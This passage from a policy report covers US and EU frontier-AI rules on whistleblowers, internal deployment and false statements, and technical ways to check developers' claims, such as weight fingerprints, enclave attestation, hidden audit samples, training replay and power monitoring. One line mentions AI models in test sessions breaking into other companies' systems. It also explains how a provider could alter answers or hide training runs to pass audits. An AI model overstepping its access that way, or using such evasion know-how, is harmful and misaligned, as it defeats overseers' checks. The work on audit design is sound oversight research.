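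If a safety researcher tells the attorney general that a published test summary is false and the company dismisses her, she must show in court that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps her because an employee can rarely prove what her manager was thinking. She can also ask for a temporary order against the company during the case, and if she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

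California's general labour law also protects any employee in the state who reports a suspected breach of a statute, according to Kodama and Chen (2026) in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, METR's guide for laboratory staff. An engineer outside the safety team could therefore report a false statement about catastrophic risk with this protection. But if the engineer reported a danger that broke no law, the special protection in SB 53 would not apply. Kodama and Chen advise staff to consult a lawyer before reporting. This is sensible because so much depends on the person's job, the content of the report and who receives it.

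Illinois protects the same group of employees as California and also lets them report to its emergency management agency. Its act leaves out California's special rules on evidence, temporary orders and legal fees, though Illinois's general whistleblower law still applies. New York removed employee protections from the RAISE Act, but its general labour law protects workers who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law or a substantial danger to public safety. In the EU, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection since August 2026 when they report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has an online reporting tool.

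None of the three state acts offers whistleblowers a reward. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors nationwide, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

### Models used only inside the company

A developer may use its strongest model to write code or run experiments for months without releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that such models often have fewer safeguards and more access to company systems than public models. Customers and outside researchers cannot notice problems with a model they have never used, so a false statement about it is less likely to be discovered.

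The state laws partly cover unreleased models. Their ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to a frontier model whether or not the developer releases it. A large developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, whereas New York and Illinois allow one only if the state agrees.

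The transparency report is due only when the developer makes a model available to others. The framework must explain how the developer reviews risks before using a model "extensively" internally, but none of the three acts defines "extensively." Kwon and Casper also note that officials receive summaries, not the underlying test data, and cannot independently verify those summaries. New York's disclosure statement identifies the developer but not the models it uses internally.

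A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has almost the opposite weakness. According to Kwon and Casper, it would let officials request a model's code, training data and weights, but enforcement would apply only to models released outside the company. Officials could therefore check a claim about a public model but could not enforce the rules on a more powerful one that the company had not released.

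### Complaints so far

As of early December 2026, no attorney general appears to have announced a case under SB 53, and the other two state laws have not taken effect. In the best-known allegation, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do so.

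The dispute shows that a framework's wording can determine whether a developer has broken the law. If the promise was ambiguous, OpenAI could argue that its reading was reasonable and that its statements about compliance fell within the good-faith exception. But OpenAI also has a separate duty to follow the framework, and that duty has no such exception. An outsider can compare two published documents, as the Midas Project did, but cannot easily test OpenAI's judgement about how independently the model could work.

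Shareholders have made more progress against Cruise. In *Shamoon v. GM*, investors accused GM and Cruise of misleading them about self-driving technology and the 2023 crash. In March 2025, a federal court let key claims proceed. According to Pao and colleagues, the court compared Cruise's public statements with the account that emerged through its regulators, and found the differences were enough to support the investors' allegations of both falsity and intent.

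### The FRONTIER Act and state law

The main federal proposal of 2026 is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive developers' reports. The text lists Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as sponsor, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has published it on her official website.

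The bill's own ban on false statements is narrower than the states'. It covers only a developer's transparency reports, and applies only if the developer knew that a statement was inaccurate or gave a false impression. Its exception for statements made in good faith seems redundant, since a company that knowingly misleads people can hardly be acting in good faith. But developers would send their incident reports and risk summaries to a federal official instead of a California one, so the general federal crimes would apply. An employee who lied in those reports could therefore face prison, even though the bill creates no new crime of lying.

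Civil penalties would also be heavier, at up to $1 million per violation. Each day that a violation continues counts as a separate violation. If a court treated a misleading transparency report as a continuing violation, leaving it online for 100 days could cost the developer up to $100 million.

The federal bill would apply its strictest checks to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" with access to their staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier would describe any material limits on what it could see, and would send its reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. In Illinois, the auditor's report goes to the developer first. Federal officials could request the unredacted reports and supporting material,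 and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings. The developer would still choose its verifier, and the bill gives officials no power to enter premises or test models themselves.

In exchange, the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Those areas include most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A state might argue that its existing duties are not "new", but that argument looks uncertain because the bill also bars enforcement. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue over violations of the federal rules.

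The bill contains no whistleblower section. General labour laws such as California's would remain in force because they don't single out AI developers. The status of the special protections in SB 53 and SB 315 is less clear, because they single out developers but mainly govern how a company treats its staff. Congress could remove the doubt by adding federal protection or expressly preserving the states' rules.

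As of early December 2026, the bill does not appear to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. In December 2025, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order does not itself repeal any of them.

### Do these laws discourage companies from investigating?

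Critics of liability for statements worry that companies will write less, describe risks vaguely and avoid research that could later contradict them. There is some evidence for the worry about vagueness. Pao and colleagues, lawyers at Cooley, advise companies to look for words such as "all" and "every" in their public claims and to prefer plain, non-technical language that is harder to measure against a legal definition. A company could also reasonably conclude from the Cruise case that precision is risky, because the court let investors pursue claims over the statement that the cars had "Level 4 autonomy", a term with a technical definition, but not over the statement that they were "fully driverless".

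The same lawyers also tell companies to record the factual basis for each claim before making it, so liability does not always reduce what a company writes down. Those records would give investigators more evidence.

Avoiding research into risks is the more serious problem, and parts of SB 53 make it worse. A large developer must send California a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, so a developer that does fewer assessments has less to report. Similarly, the 15-day deadline for reporting a safety incident begins only when the developer discovers the incident.

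One remedy is to require particular content. A large developer cannot leave the results of its risk assessments out of a transparency report, and it must follow the testing its framework promises. But it can promise less in the next version of the framework if it publishes a justification for any material change. The FRONTIER Act would make it harder to weaken frameworks this way by letting the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for them. Required disclosures may face constitutional challenges. The AI company xAI is challenging a separate California law on disclosing training data, although a judge refused in March 2026 to suspend that law while the case continues.

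The good-faith exception also answers part of the objection, since it protects a company that tests carefully and turns out to be wrong. It gives less protection to a company that declares a model safe without checking, because such a statement may be sincere but is hardly reasonable. Developers therefore have a reason to test before making reassuring claims. A developer that prefers not to test can say so, and officials then know what to ask about. However, the exception does not apply to shareholder lawsuits under securities law, which may worry a large developer much more than a $1 million fine.

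Deliberate ignorance is riskier for a developer when the law protects employees who report concerns. California and Illinois require large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and share reports at least quarterly with directors and officers, except any whom the report accuses. Pao and colleagues describe a similar Connecticut law that requires quarterly summaries for officers and directors. These channels produce records that managers might have preferred not to have. An employee can report that the company skipped a test its framework promised, even though there is no test result to disclose.

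Confidentiality can reduce developers' remaining fear of keeping written records. All three states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public-records requests, but a court can still order a developer to produce its own copies. Weakening the bans on false statements would probably do little more to encourage research, because the state fines are already too small to worry a large developer. A legal duty to run specified tests would address the problem more directly, because a company could no longer protect itself by choosing not to look for risks.

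## Checking that the model and training records shown are the real ones

The AI Office can test a model but has no set procedure for confirming that it is the one the public uses. Officials also need to know whether the training records they receive are complete and unaltered.

### Is it the same model?

A developer could show an auditor a model that behaves differently from the one its users get. The most direct check is a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short string of characters computed from the file with a public formula called a hash function. Changing one number out of a trillion produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. If the developer gives a regulator the fingerprint when it releases the model, officials can later recompute it from the file they receive and check whether the two match.

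A fingerprint match proves that the files are identical, but not that the company's servers are running them. It also doesn't cover the rest of the product, such as the standing instructions and the filters that block dangerous requests, which can change how a model behaves without altering its weights. Compressing the weights to save money changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves almost exactly as before. A regulator would therefore need fingerprints of every version in use, including its instructions and filters, and a new set after each update.

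Outsiders who can't see a model's weights can compare its answers with those expected from the model it is claimed to be. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that asks questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where each model has its own stable pattern of right and wrong answers. Across 16 commercial services and eight model families, the test caught all 155 substitutions of one model for another and raised no false alarms. Of 28 services then tested that resell access to well-known models, seven gave answers inconsistent with the model they claimed to sell.

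Such tests are better at spotting a different model than a modified one. According to *CertClaim* (2026), they usually compare a service with one reference configuration, so an honest provider that changes its settings can look as if it has swapped the model. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to question the developer, but not proof of deception. A modified version of the claimed model can still look most like the original. This is a serious weakness for a safety regulator, who may worry less about a cheap substitute than about the same model with weaker safeguards.

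### Proof from the hardware

Hardware attestation links a fingerprint of a piece of software to the computer running it. Some chips can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering what is inside. The chip takes a fingerprint of the software it loads there and signs it with a secret key meant never to leave the chip. Anyone can then check the signature against the manufacturer's public key.

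*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype audit that runs inside an enclave. The developer and the auditor first confirm that the enclave is genuine and runs software they both trust. The developer then sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends it encrypted test questions and code. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record containing the result and fingerprints of the model and the test. When a customer later uses the model, an enclave first checks that the weights match the published fingerprint, then signs each answer. An official could pose as a customer and confirm that the answers came from the audited model.

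The prototype used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in compressed form, and ran it on ordinary processors because the chosen enclaves did not support the graphics chips that normally run AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Using ordinary processors thus raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave slightly more than doubled it again. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on suitable graphics chips could cut the overhead to about five times the normal cost. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) reports a negligible delay on one such chip, Nvidia's H100, for a model with 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights).

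Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a model that fits on one chip. But the largest models run on many chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted output from a single chip might not give auditors enough information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attestation on AI chips still needs research and development before regulators can rely on it.

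Attestation also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, as *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) acknowledges. The paper also notes that in some systems the chip doesn't measure the model itself. A valid signature may then show that the right software started, but not which weights it loaded. Attestation is weaker still if the developer designs its own chips, because the company would be vouching for itself.

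In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial of enclaves on one of its commercial models. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, a post by the nonprofit that supplied the software, two outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. They were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, the auditing institute where Miles Brundage works. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used GPT-2, a small public model, as a stand-in.

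Using a real commercial model was a clear advance, although Flash-Lite is a small model from an older generation. But the trial was designed to protect both sides' secrets. To confirm that a developer has shown them the real model, officials would also need evidence that customers get answers from the same weights. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that Google and Amazon sell enclaves to their cloud customers but do not offer them through the interfaces of their main AI model services, so ordinary users of those services cannot yet check this.

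### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) proposes an audit in which the provider does not know which of its answers the auditor will read. The auditor and the provider first agree on a large pool of questions. The provider answers all of them and commits to its answers, so it cannot change them later. The auditor then reads a random sample using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that lets someone look up entries in a database without the database's owner learning which ones. The provider still knows that an audit is happening and sees every question in the pool.

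It assumes that a regulator can make the provider take part and that the pool resembles real use. The auditor also needs some check questions whose genuine answers it already knows, for example from asking the public service beforehand, so that it can detect whether the provider has altered its answers to them.

The paper considers audits for bias, such as whether a yes-or-no system approves men and women at different rates. Suppose the gap between two equally large groups exceeds the permitted limit by one percentage point. If the provider knows which 400 questions the auditor will use, it can hide the excess by changing two answers. If the auditor samples secretly from a larger pool, the provider has to change answers throughout the pool, plus some extra in case the sample is unfavourable. Each additional change makes the provider more likely to alter a check question.

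Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for simple prediction models trained on three datasets, not for language models. They assumed that the provider wanted to hide half of the gap and that the auditor had 50 check questions.

| Dataset and groups compared | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, hidden sample |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal reoffending, by race | 68% | 90% |
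| Credit card default, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection was rare in the hate speech data because the smaller group made up only 8 per cent of the pool and the gap was tiny, so hiding it took few changes.

The improvement also depends on how cautious the provider is. The calculation assumes that the provider wants at least an 80 per cent chance of passing. In all seven comparisons, this led the provider to remove the whole gap instead of half, so the share of altered answers roughly doubled. A provider willing to accept a 50 per cent chance of passing would alter about the same share as in an ordinary audit, and the hidden sample would add little to the chance of detection.

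With the encryption, reading one answer from a one-gigabyte database takes only about an eighth of a second and less than a megabyte of data. But answering the whole pool could take a lot of computing if each question is a task that takes a frontier model hours. A shared pool would also show the developer what the auditors are interested in, which the enclave trial avoided. And a language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a changed answer is weaker evidence of tampering. The method is therefore better suited to checking systems that make many yes-or-no decisions than to testing for dangerous abilities.

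### Fingerprints lodged during training

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. A developer can give a regulator or another third party a fingerprint of each checkpoint and of the data and code used to produce it. These cryptographic commitments do not disclose what is in the files, but they make any later change detectable. The developer can also combine thousands of fingerprints into one, called a Merkle root, and later prove that a particular file's fingerprint was included without showing the other files.

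A commitment could have simplified the dispute over OpenAI's deleted book datasets. If OpenAI had lodged fingerprints of the datasets when it made them, the authors could have checked whether the recovered copies were complete, although the fingerprints could not have restored missing text. Commitments also work for test logs. If Anthropic had lodged a fingerprint of its test sessions every night, an investigator could later confirm that nobody had edited the sessions in which its models broke into other companies' systems.

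A commitment, like a drug factory's audit trail, cannot show that a record was true when it was made. A developer could submit the fingerprint of an invented file, and the file would match it in every later check.

### Replaying part of a training run

A verifier can check whether a training record is true by repeating some of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how to verify what data a model learned from, building on a 2021 scheme for proving who had trained a model. The developer hands over its data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains it on the data that the record lists next, and sees whether the result is close to the developer's next checkpoint. If the developer used substantially different data, the two should differ.

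Replaying every run in full would require a government to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues therefore added tests that need less computing. One of them uses the tendency of a model to do unusually well on text it has just been trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the text that the developer says was used immediately before it, the record is suspicious. Running the new tests on 1 per cent of the data takes about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training, not counting any replays.

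They also require the developer to use a fingerprint of the whole dataset to set the order in which the model sees the data. Changing a single document would change the entire order, so the developer could not later substitute another dataset and claim that it had produced the same checkpoints.

In experiments, mainly on GPT-2, these tests exposed invented checkpoints and data that the developer falsely claimed to have used. Replaying the affected segments also revealed undeclared data. But the method can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so Choi and colleagues say it cannot yet detect copyright violations. It provides better evidence about the bulk of a model's training data than about whether a particular book was included.

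The fixed order does not work for reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, which do not exist in advance. This gap is growing. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that developers now rely heavily on training after the initial stage of learning from text, and that this later training can use significant computing power and improve a model's abilities.

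Later work deals with how to choose the segments. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the developer first commits to all the checkpoints from one pass through the data. A source of randomness that neither side could have predicted then selects the segments the verifier will replay, so the developer cannot prepare those segments specially. After the selection, the developer can delete the other checkpoints to save space.

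### How many segments to check

Suppose 1 per cent of a run's segments are false and a replay always recognises a false one. A single random check then has a 99 per cent chance of missing the deception. The chance that 300 checks all miss it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 per cent, so the verifier finds at least one false segment with about 95 per cent probability. In general, if a share s of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one is

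1 − (1 − s)^k.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The length of the run hardly affects these numbers, which makes sampling attractive for very large models. Three hundred checks would cover 30 per cent of a run with 1,000 segments but only 0.3 per cent of one with 100,000. If the longer run cost $100 million, replaying 300 segments would cost about $300,000 in computing.

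A 95 per cent chance of detection would satisfy the deterrence condition in almost all the earlier examples. But random checks are poor at finding a deception confined to a few segments, as the last row shows, so verifiers should also replay segments that look odd, such as those with an unusually large change in the weights between two checkpoints.

Shorter segments require more storage. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so 100,000 checkpoints would need 200 petabytes. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, deleting checkpoints after each pass through the data reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. A developer who trains on most of its data only once would have to commit and delete more often to reduce storage by as much.

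### Why an honest rerun gives different numbers

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different total. AI chips split each calculation among many small units, which can finish in varying order. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the same computation can therefore give different results on different hardware, or even on the same hardware if the work is scheduled differently. These small differences add up over a training run.

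Replays of short training segments stay close enough to the original run to compare, so the verifier accepts any result within a set tolerance. Too wide a tolerance lets small alterations pass, and too narrow a one fails honest developers. SciCheck, which combines replay with statistical tests, rejected up to 4.4 per cent of honest runs in its experiments. A failed check should therefore lead to questions and further replays before anyone considers a fine.

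Developers could make their computations exactly repeatable, but *OVIG* (2026) considers this difficult when training is optimised for speed. They could instead provide a cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly, without anyone having to rerun it or allow for differences in the results. *OVIG* considers such proofs still too costly for routine training of large models.

The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce a segment, and that hardware may be scarce or unique to the developer. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could rerun a chosen segment on its own machines and save more checkpoints within it. The verifier would then pick a smaller piece of that segment, and the two would repeat the process until a piece was small enough for the verifier to replay.

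### Protecting secrets during a check

In its basic form, replay gives the verifier the developer's training data and code as well as the weights, so anyone who stole these files could also learn much of how the model was made. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer disclose only fingerprints at first, then supply the files on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to outside networks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar data centre for checking agreements between governments. Either facility would hold several companies' secrets, so it would need strong protection against theft.

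Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators especially poorly. Enclaves can protect both sides, and the US standards agency, NIST, is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind.

Developers also have their own reasons to adopt enclaves. Anthropic and the security company Irregular have published a design that uses enclaves to protect a model's weights from theft while the model is being served. If developers install enclaves for security, adding attestation for regulators should cost less.

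An enclave also limits what evaluators can see. The EU's rules let the Commission ask for access to a model's weights and internal state, which an enclave that only ran prepared questions would not provide. But it would let officials run many tests without keeping a copy of the weights that someone could steal.

### Runs and tests that nobody declared

Even perfect commitments cannot reveal a training run that the developer never declared, because there is no fingerprint to check. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) distinguishes correctness (whether declared chips are doing what their owner says) from completeness (whether the owner has declared all its chips). Replay addresses only correctness, so a developer could pass every replay of its public model without disclosing that it had trained another.

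Brundage and colleagues say that the audits feasible today, levels 1 and 2 on their scale, cannot detect undisclosed training runs. Level 3 audits could detect large ones, provided the auditors can reliably track how a company uses its computing power.

Compute accounting relies on simple arithmetic. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the developer's declared training, testing and customer service add up to 6.5 million, it has to explain the other 700,000. Some chips will have been idle or broken. But if the chips were H100s working at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the missing hours would be enough for about 10²⁴ operations. That is only 1 per cent of the threshold in the American state laws, but it could be plenty to train an existing model further.

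The developer usually writes the usage logs, so auditors need another source to compare them with. A cloud provider's bills are useful because another company issued them and keeps its own copy. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggests auditing organisations suspected of making undisclosed purchases of computing equipment or services, much as financial investigators look for people who split up payments to avoid reporting rules. Cloud bills help less when a developer owns its data centres, although it still has to buy chips and electricity.

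Chips could also keep their own records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes chips that occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and estimates that this is one to five years away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that the hardware issue a certificate for each job, but treats checking for hidden or deleted certificates as a separate task.

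Electricity use is harder for a developer to misreport if someone else owns the meter. Training usually alternates between heavy calculation and communication among chips about once a second, which makes power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a site whose owner said it was only answering users' queries. When the owner did not try to hide the training, the method recognised at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Testing an honest site every five minutes would therefore produce about three false alarms a day, so officials would have to combine readings over longer periods. The method is less useful at a site where the developer openly trains models, because it does not show which model is being trained.

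Parshall uses electricity grid data to look for undeclared sites. Utilities already do something similar. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the power leaving its substations with customers' meter readings to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. Parshall estimates that the growers' sites used about as much power as a cluster of 16 H100 chips. A training run of 10²⁷ operations within two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, as much power as 26,000 homes use. Satellites can readily spot sites of that size. At the same speed, a run at the state laws' threshold would take about ten weeks.

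None of these methods would detect an undisclosed safety test. A test that reveals a dangerous ability might use too little computing to stand out from the company's other work. A developer can number its test records and include in each one a fingerprint of the previous record, so that deleting an entry is detectable. But this doesn't reveal tests run outside the logging system.

Investigators therefore also need testimony from people who know what happened. They can interview engineers separately about which models they trained and which tests they ran, then compare the answers with the logs. If 20 employees know about a hidden run and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. In practice, the chances are not independent, because fear of dismissal may silence all 20. Protecting whistleblowers can therefore affect many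 potential reports at once. The level 4 audits described by Brundage and colleagues include rewards for reporting unaccounted-for computing.

### How close these methods are to use

Developers can calculate weight fingerprints with standard software today. For most of the other methods, experiments are still far from frontier scale.

| Method | Trials so far |
|---|---|
| Behavioural fingerprints | Commercial services, including ones selling access to Claude |
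| Enclaves | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to keep weights and questions secret |
| Hidden audit samples | Simple prediction models on three datasets |
| Replay of training segments | GPT-2 with 124 million parameters; SciCheck's models had at most 500,000 |
| Power readings from a data centre | Simulated data |
| Power readings from the grid | Real cases of electricity theft and cryptocurrency mining; calculations for AI |
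| Bills, interviews and insiders | Ordinary investigations in other industries |

By a common rule of thumb, Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run used about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold in the state laws is about 15 million times higher. Replay may still work at that scale, because the sampling arithmetic is the same and the memorisation that Choi and colleagues rely on became clearer in larger models. But frontier training involves many more chips, frequent hardware failures and a lot of reinforcement learning, which their experiments did not cover.

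SciCheck's full procedure would be far too expensive for a frontier model. It costs 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as repeating the training once, mainly because the verifier trains a reference model for comparison. A regulator could instead use just SciCheck's commitments and random replays.

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a whole audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, at least $1 million at level 2 and several million dollars a year at levels 3 and 4. For a developer at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Until then, regulators will have to rely mostly on bills, interviews and insiders to find out about undeclared runs.
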